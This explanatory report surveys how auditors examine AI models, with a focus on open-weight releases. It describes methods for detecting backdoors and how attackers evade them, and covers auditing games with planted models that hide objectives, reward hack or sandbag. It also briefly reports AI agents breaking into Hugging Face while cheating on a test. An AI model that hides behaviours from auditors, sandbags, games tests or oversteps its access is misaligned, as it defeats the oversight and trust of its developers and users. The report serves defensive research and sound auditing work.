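The method did much worse against attackers who tried to evade it. It examines only the early layers, so when an attacker left those layers out of the poisoning and disguised the gap with random noise, it found none of eight triggers, and every backdoor still worked. An attacker who knows the formula can also penalise a high score during training. That kept the trigger out of first place in all eight models Khilar tried, again without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, so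 a longer list of candidates would have included it. But Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms a longer list would produce.

False alarms were already a problem when clean models had different training settings. The original test flagged two of six clean models, and Khilar had to rescale the differences to get this down to zero.

It's also unclear whether the method works on models of the size people use, since none of the models Khilar tested had more than about half a billion weights. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). TrojAI, a US government research programme, also concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

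### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Khilar's method uses the base model to look for a trigger, but an auditor can also use the base model to look for the bad behaviour. For *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Some had an odd string as the trigger, and others had a topic. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and another took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever someone asked about him.

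The researchers compared each model's weights, internal activity on ordinary text, or output probabilities with those of its base model. They converted the differences into ranked lists of words, so a good method should put "whale" near the top for a whale backdoor. Their best method, which used the weights, ranked a relevant word in the top ten of 72,558 in 11 of 12 settings.

The researchers knew which words to look for and used the rankings to compare methods, so the result doesn't mean the method would have detected 11 of 12 backdoors. A real auditor would get a list containing "whale", several function words and some fragments, and would have to decide whether it indicated a backdoor.

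Different evasions work against different comparisons. An attacker can train the model not to raise the probability of the telltale words when the trigger is absent. This pushed the whale words from 1st place to 8,582nd in the comparison of output probabilities, but barely affected the best weight-based method. To evade the weight-based methods, an attacker can reorder the units inside a layer and rearrange the connected weights to match. The model gives exactly the same answers, but a direct comparison with the base model shows differences almost everywhere. No method resisted both evasions. An auditor could run more than one comparison, though an attacker could combine evasions.

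Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that one apparent success was misleading. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in one version of the experiment, words associated with refusing ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The words ranked high because the fine-tuning involved refusals, not because a trigger switched them off.

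All these comparisons assume that the base model is clean. If someone planted the backdoor before the base model's release, both versions will contain it and the subtraction may cancel it out. An auditor of a newly trained base model therefore has nothing suitable to subtract.

### Reading internal activity

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, partly avoid needing the exact earlier version. They take a public model they assume is clean, possibly from a different family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the backdoor. They then run a wider range of prompts through both models and look for where their internal activity differs most.

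One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter also stood out, as did prompts about an obsession with another fictional series. An auditor who had never heard of the backdoor could use these prompts to narrow down the trigger.

On all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger differed from ordinary ones by about seven standard deviations or more. But an auditor wouldn't have those prompts and would have to rely on related ones, which don't exist for a trigger made of arbitrary characters. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, works best on fixed strings that the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to get one of their own backdoored models to leak its training data, as that scanner requires, but found only weak evidence of memorisation.

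Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. They conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. At one setting, though, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st to 31st out of 518 groups. A backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker. The models in these tests had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit required a new round of fine-tuning. The researchers warn against treating a clean result as a safety certificate.

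Other studies of internal activity report cleaner results, but they start with information that an auditor wouldn't have. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found that one internal feature of a small model was active only when the trigger was present. It caught 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. It couldn't have caught more, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar selected the feature using labels that showed which samples were triggered. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers because they had planted them.

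Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the trigger. They assumed the trigger was something meaningful, such as "the year is 2028", and not a random string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Auditors looking for hidden goals face a related problem, but a goal can affect behaviour without a specific trigger.

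| Approach | What the auditor needs | Largest backdoored model tested | Important weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering leaked triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The suspect's files | 14 billion weights | The model has to have memorised the trigger, and the final check has to suit the behaviour |
| Reading weights without running the suspect (Khilar) | The suspect's weights, its base model, and several clean fine-tuned versions | About 0.5 billion | An attacker who knows the formula can hide the trigger at no cost |
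| Comparing with the base model (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Both models' weights | 4 billion | Each comparison has a known evasion, and the base must be clean |
| Comparing internal activity with an imitator (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's weights, a clean public model, and compute for fine-tuning | 7–9 billion | Arbitrary strings have no related prompts to give them away |

### Scanning ten thousand models

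Suppose a site that hosts models scans everything people upload, and 10 of its 10,000 models have backdoors. A scanner with a detection rate of 88% should catch about 9 of the 10. If it also flags 1% of clean models, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

In general, if a fraction *b* of models have backdoors, the scanner detects a fraction *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean models, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

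$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

With *b* = 0.001, *d* = 0.88 and *f* = 0.01, this comes to 8%. Improving detection to 100% would raise it only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms in its test, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the rate is as low as 1%. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be (1 − *f*)¹³. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 21%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. At that rate, the site would get more than 2,000 false alarms. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

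A false alarm may not take long to check, because the scanner reports the suspicious phrase and a reviewer can try it and see what changes. She might quickly dismiss the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. In the example with a 1% false alarm rate, the site would have to review about 109 models instead of 10,000, so scanning could well be worthwhile.

The missed backdoors are harder to deal with. A model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. But this assumes that the scan detects 88% of the backdoors attackers upload, and nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers made for their own tests. The figure of 10 backdoored models in 10,000 is also invented, because these tests don't show how common backdoors are.

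### What no practical test can find

Better scanners can't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that, for some backdoors, no test that finishes in a feasible amount of time can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one with noticeably better odds than guessing.

Their broadest result applies to any machine-learning model, but only to auditors with black-box access. If secure digital signatures exist, as most internet users already assume in practice, someone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that these auditors can't find.

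They also proved a result for white-box access, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks that start from randomly chosen features and learn how to combine them, which Khilar describes as two-layer networks. The proof assumes that the mathematical problems known as continuous learning with errors and sparse PCA are too hard to solve in a feasible amount of time. Researchers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it. For these networks, an auditor who has the weights and the training data still can't find the backdoor. The trainer can plant it even while following an agreed procedure on agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers.

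Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues later extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image models, and that Bogdanov and colleagues proved it for a class of deeper networks, even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

The black-box result is a reason not to rely on a provider's public service when checking today's language models for backdoors. Releasing the weights, or giving auditors vetted access to them, removes the attacker's black-box guarantee but doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. The white-box results make it unrealistic to expect a scanner that can certify every model. They are also a reason to want evidence of how the developer produced the weights, including the data and the random numbers, as well as an inspection of the finished file.

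The theorems concern a trainer who deliberately constructs the weights to hide a backdoor. They don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, or that Microsoft's scanner can't find the kind it was built for. An attacker who only poisons some training examples has less control over the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning can only install a rule for recognising the trigger that ordinary training can learn, and that someone with the weights can reconstruct any such rule. If the argument is right, these backdoors can in principle be found. Existing scanners can still miss them, as Khilar's did when the attacker trained the model to evade its formula.

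An auditor might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, a possibility Goldwasser and three colleagues studied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Removal would help someone who has the weights and can change them, but it wouldn't reveal who planted the backdoor or which other models have it.

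## What access to weights adds to tests of behaviour

Backdoor scanners need a model's weights because an auditor has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. Many other faults have no secret trigger. A model that flatters people or slants its answers about politics does so in ordinary conversation, so an auditor who asks enough good questions may catch it through a public service. The weights could still help her decide where to look, or allow her to retrain the model and see what changes.

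Researchers use auditing games to study how much access to weights helps auditors. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means chasing high scores in training instead of doing the task the scores are meant to measure. Its makers had also trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four human teams found it.

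The result is encouraging, but the score doesn't isolate the value of the weights, because Marks and colleagues also used methods that require only control over the model's input text. One of these, like Microsoft's backdoor scanner, makes the model write the user's next message, which may contain information the model has learned to keep out of its replies.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

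*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, four for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Two of the four models with each behaviour learned it from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a harsher one, which also penalised confessions, for the other.

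The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect and write the suspect's system prompt, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if a second model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each combination of suspect and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | What the tool requires | Success rate |
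|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the suspect continues plain text outside the chat format | Control over the raw prompt | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | Control over the raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control over the raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the suspect's reply, with a helper model | Control over the reply's first words | 51.6% |
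| Steering towards honesty | The weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and they did well because the helper supplied the prompts. When the agent had to think of its own prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

The agent also tried five white-box tools. Two of them steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, *v*, to its internal activity, *a*, partway through the calculation:

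$$a' = a + v$$

To get *v* for honesty, the researchers subtracted the model's activity on dishonest responses from its activity on honest ones. The other tools only read the activity. For instance, a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation". An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the activity in words.

The white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate barely changed for models trained on conversations. For models with the harsher training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

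A tool can do harm by wasting the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Other tools gave accurate hints that the agent couldn't use. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were close to the actual fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

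Where a white-box tool succeeded, a black-box tool usually could too. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. With the helper and either prefilling or text completion, it found the behaviour in 15. No white-box tool helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write user messages revealed this favouritism in 15 runs out of 16 for one version and 14 for another, as the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

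Access to weights can still help auditors despite this result. The comparison was a little uneven, since three of the white-box tools read the model's activity on a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, while the helper wrote new prompts to suit the agent's hints. The black-box tests also used more access than most customers get. A chat service that inserts its own markers around each message rules out text completion and writing the user's turn, and a provider can forbid prefilling as well. Someone who has downloaded the weights can always do all three, so the black-box results include part of the practical benefit of having the weights.

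*AuditBench* also has no tool that retrains the suspect model, though retraining is the most drastic thing an auditor can do with weights. It doesn't penalise false accusations either, since every suspect had a planted behaviour and the agent could succeed even if it was wrong nine times out of ten.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested retraining and counted false accusations of sandbagging, which is when a model conceals how capable it is. If a model sandbagged on a test of hacking ability, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, conducted the study with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

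A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were benign, though two had harmless quirks such as switching languages in the middle of a problem. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging. It had the weights throughout, but in the first phase (160 person-hours) it was allowed only to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine internal activity. In the second phase (80 person-hours) it could also retrain the models.

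| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team had relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, and the benign models' quirks looked suspicious.

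Internal activity gave better evidence. The team used linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the model's activity, with multipliers chosen so that the total is high when the model is being deceptive. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks. The team had no good way of telling which scores to trust, so it didn't rely on them much. Taylor and colleagues think the team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them more.

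The blue team caught Cedar underperforming by training it on a single correct answer to a test question, after which its scores rose sharply. The team did not have time to try this on the hacking challenges, where Oak was underperforming, and wrongly lowered its estimate for Oak. Two of the team's five final judgments were correct.

Analysis after the game suggested that with more time, the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. But by then the researchers knew the answers, and training also raised some scores of the benign model Baobab. This is the main difficulty with using retraining to detect sandbagging. Training on one correct example always restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Retraining is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting whether it was sandbagging.

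These figures come from only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team, so they can't give a reliable detection rate. The red team also planted the sandbagging directly, which may make it easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. Even so, the game suggests that being able to retrain a model matters more than being able to read its weights. A provider could let auditors do some of this retraining through a fine-tuning service, as long as they could train on the questions they cared about.

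### Testing without permission

Outsiders who download weights often use them for ordinary tests. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded it from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. CAISI didn't need an account or Z.ai's agreement because it sent no queries to the company's service.

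Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tested all three. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

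CAISI also checked the claims Z.ai had made, and reproduced the company's scores on two public tests. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which Z.ai could not have used to train the model.

None of this involved reading internal activity or retraining. Downloading the model let CAISI control the test conditions, including exactly which version it tested. One drawback is that Z.ai's own service may behave differently, especially on safeguards. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of three closed American models, using versions of those models with some safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so CAISI depended on the developers for them.

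Independent researchers have used public weights for work that requires access to a model's internals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. They cite work on R1 by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internal activity. Goodfire also built and published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3, which *AuditBench* used. Both *AuditBench* and the sandbagging games were built on public weights, so research into how to audit models also depends partly on such releases.

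### Auditors inside the company

An auditor doesn't need the weights to be public. With vetted access, she can study and retrain the model without anyone else getting a copy to misuse. The experiments support this, because any advantage the teams got from studying internal activity or retraining would also have been available with a private copy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) compared what seven companies offered outside safety researchers. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of their leading models. Google and xAI had published weights only for lesser models, and OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service. For Anthropic, it listed the employee-level access given to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

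Vetted access has grown since then, though much of it concerns documents and records more than weights. In October 2025 METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic supplied the full and redacted versions of the draft, and METR obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

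In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

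METR followed on 15 October, under terms Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

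OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that what it provides will depend on the evaluation and may include model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

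Investigators with this kind of access can answer questions that they couldn't answer by downloading the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and METR helped investigate. METR's proposed method for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying how the company trained the model. Someone with only the finished weights could test whether the model was inclined to do the same again, but couldn't work out what had happened.

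In another respect, the embedded evaluators get less access than anyone who downloads an open-weight model. METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which developers of open-weight models normally publish because people need it to run the weights. At OpenAI, METR can draw samples from checkpoints, which is closer to querying a model than to inspecting it. "Employee-level access" therefore only partly overlaps with white-box access.

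### Who chooses the questions

The usual reply to the objection is that the developer still chooses the auditors, the questions and, to some extent, what the public learns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assumes that developers may decide when to bring in outside assessors and how much to involve them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

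OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators limit what they can examine and publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's project is narrower than the broad survey it had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. They have a grievance, but they had also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

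Under the terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But readers still can't examine the missing evidence, even when they know it is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns an Anthropic report that relies substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Having to trust METR instead of Anthropic is an improvement for readers, but they can't check the evidence themselves.

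With public weights, a second auditor can repeat the first one's test, which matters because auditors make a lot of mistakes. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, a competent team with 160 hours wrongly judged three models to be sandbagging and missed one that was. If a vetted auditor made the same mistakes about a closed model, few people would be able to notice. More auditors would also produce more false accusations, but other people could use the public weights to test each accusation and reject the false ones.

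*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this wider pool of evaluators among the main benefits of release. Some of the people who wrote it work for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in the argument. The size of the benefit depends on how many outsiders have the skill and hardware to study a large model, much as the safety of public code depends on how many people read it.

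Auditors' need for good technical access therefore seems a weak reason for publication, since a willing developer can give them that access, along with records that no release includes. The stronger argument is that publication lets auditors test models whose developers would otherwise refuse access or grant it only on their own terms. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, but anyone who wants to test Anthropic's internal models needs Anthropic's.

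### Repairing a model after release

Finding a fault is only useful if someone acts on it, and closed models have a clear advantage here. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI returned all its users to an earlier version.

Later that year CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but its team then combined them with a hijacking attack and took control of the agent's computer in about half its attempts. OpenAI had given the team early access and describes the collaboration as a quick way to get such flaws fixed. Neither this case nor the GPT-4o case required published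 weights.

If an auditor finds a serious fault in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish corrected weights and withdraw the old file. But it can't change the copies people already have, and it doesn't know where most of them are. People were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation, noting that a fix works only if the developers who build on a model choose to adopt it.

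This resembles the patch gap in ordinary software, but it can be harder to close. A correction to code usually changes a few lines, whereas corrected weights are a whole new file, and the model may behave differently in ways unrelated to the fault. Someone who has fine-tuned the old version loses that work by switching to the new one. They have to fine-tune again and then check that the correction survived, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. People who want the fault, because it lets them do something the developer tried to prevent, have no reason to update.

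People who hold a model's weights can repair their own copies. In the sandbagging games, training on a single example was enough to restore full performance, without the original developer's help. A customer of a closed service who finds a fault can only report it, and the fault stays if the provider decides the behaviour is acceptable.

Audits are most useful before publication, because a developer can't recall published weights. Casper and colleagues propose a staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through a restricted service, watches for unexpected problems, and publishes the weights only after dealing with them. Vetted auditors could examine the weights during that period, when the developer can still correct a fault in every copy or decide not to publish. Outsiders who report a fault after publication may still protect users who act on the warning, but they also reveal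 the fault to everyone else, and some copies will never be fixed.

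## Tracing weights back to their data and training code

An auditor who finds a fault in a model often wants to know what caused it. If the cause was bad training examples, other models trained on them may have the same fault, and the developer can remove them before the next training run. But she can't work this out from the weights, which are the sum of a huge number of small adjustments, because the file doesn't record which examples caused which adjustments. Microsoft's backdoor scanner can get a model to repeat some of its training text, but this recovers only fragments of the dataset.

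### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

With ordinary software, a tester can check directly whether a program came from its published source code by compiling that code with the same tools the developer used and comparing the result with the developer's file. If the project has set up its tools so that compiling always gives identical output, a single differing byte shows that the developer's file was built from different source code or with different tools. A simpler comparison, between packages and public source, exposed the extra line in xz.

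For a large model, the equivalent is to repeat the whole training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much compute as all the developers it checked combined.

Repeating a training run usually wouldn't produce the same weights, even with the same code, data and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Chips round their results, and chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. Suppose a chip rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 100, and then another 0.4, gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, so the total is 101. Real chips round far more finely, but each training step starts from the results of the last, so small differences build up. A mismatch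 in the final weights therefore doesn't prove dishonesty.

### Spot-checking a training record

Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and could give them to a verifier, along with the data, its order and the settings. The verifier could then repeat a few short stretches of training instead of the whole run. This idea, called proof-of-learning, began as a way to prove ownership of a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adapts it for a public trust that supplies training data and wants to check that a developer hasn't also used privately scraped material. The trust would test whether the starting weights look random, choose some checkpoints, retrain from each one on the recorded data, and reject the record if the result is too far from the next checkpoint.

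To decide what counts as too far, Choi and colleagues use a relative error. If *W*₀ and *W*₁ are consecutive checkpoints and *Ŵ*₁ is what the verifier gets by retraining from *W*₀, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_1 - W_1 \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_1 - W_0 \rVert + \lVert W_1 - W_0 \rVert\right)}$$

where the double bars mean distance. If both versions moved 10 units from *W*₀ and ended up 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The verifier sets a limit that allows for rounding.

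Retraining is expensive, so a dishonest developer might invent most of the checkpoints and hope that the verifier picks others. Choi and colleagues add a cheap test that a verifier can run on every stretch. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a passage *d* and weights *W*, they measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on unseen text} - \text{error on } d$$

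If the model's average error is 3.2 and its error on the passage is 2.9, *M* is 0.3. If the training record is genuine, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, but invented checkpoints don't show this jump.

A cleverer cheat would choose the starting weights or arrange the examples so that a different, innocent-looking dataset leads to the same final weights. To prevent this, the researchers calculate both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. If the developer alters even one document, the order changes completely and the checkpoints no longer match it.

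They tested the scheme on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on some of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The checks caught records spliced together from two training runs and checkpoints made by averaging others. The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when the verifier samples 1% of the data, not counting any segments of training she reruns.

These methods work much less well when the developer trains on extra data without declaring it. The verifier can't test for memorisation of text she doesn't have. She may notice that the weights changed more than usual between two checkpoints, and retraining that segment would then reveal the discrepancy. But a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Their method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where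 the training data doesn't exist in advance.

Developers may not cooperate either. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicts that they will refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Encrypting the checkpoints doesn't solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt them to retrain. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. If a developer publishes everything, this problem doesn't arise, and anyone with suitable hardware can be the verifier. Pythia was useful for the experiments because EleutherAI had published the exact order of its training data.

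Even a perfect check would establish only that the training record is accurate. If the declared dataset contains poisoned documents, an accurate record of training on them passes, so someone still has to inspect the data.

### Models with public training data

Few developers release enough for others to trace a model's weights back to their data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The exceptions come mostly from nonprofits and public bodies. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. Nvidia has published much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*,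 also counts LLM360's K2 among the exceptions. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

When an open-weight model repeats a false claim about a drug, an auditor can usually establish that the model makes the claim and perhaps retrain her copy to stop. With OLMo, she can also search the training text for the claim and test saved checkpoints to see when the model began to make it. She can then retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect documents and see whether the claim goes away. Of these steps, retraining without those documents gives the strongest evidence of cause, and it requires the data, the training code and the checkpoints together.

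In 2025 the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, which automates the search. It finds stretches of OLMo's answers that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. Common phrases appear in many documents, so it favours long, unusual ones. A prebuilt index lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds.

An OLMoTrace match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from a paraphrase in another document, which a word-for-word search would miss. OLMoTrace is therefore useful for finding candidate documents, but an auditor needs to retrain the model to test whether any of them caused the answer.

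### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The clearest case of outsiders finding a serious fault in public training data involved LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION published it in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse images. He started with LAION's estimates of how likely each image was to be unsafe, then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child protection centre helped verify the results, so he didn't have to view the images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000.

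LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following August, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

Thiel could do this because the list was public. A company's private collection of web images could have the same problem, and outsiders would have no way to check. Publication also carried a risk, since anyone who downloaded the list could use it to find illegal material. Nobody reported the problem for about twenty months, which is another reason not to assume that someone has carefully checked public data.

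The suspected entries made up about one in every 1.8 million. Thiel could find entries this rare because he could rank the images by risk and compare them with a database of fingerprints. An auditor looking for poisoned text usually has no such ranking or database.

### Finding 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs only a small number of poisoned documents to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appears in its input. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and included documents in the training data that began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random tokens.

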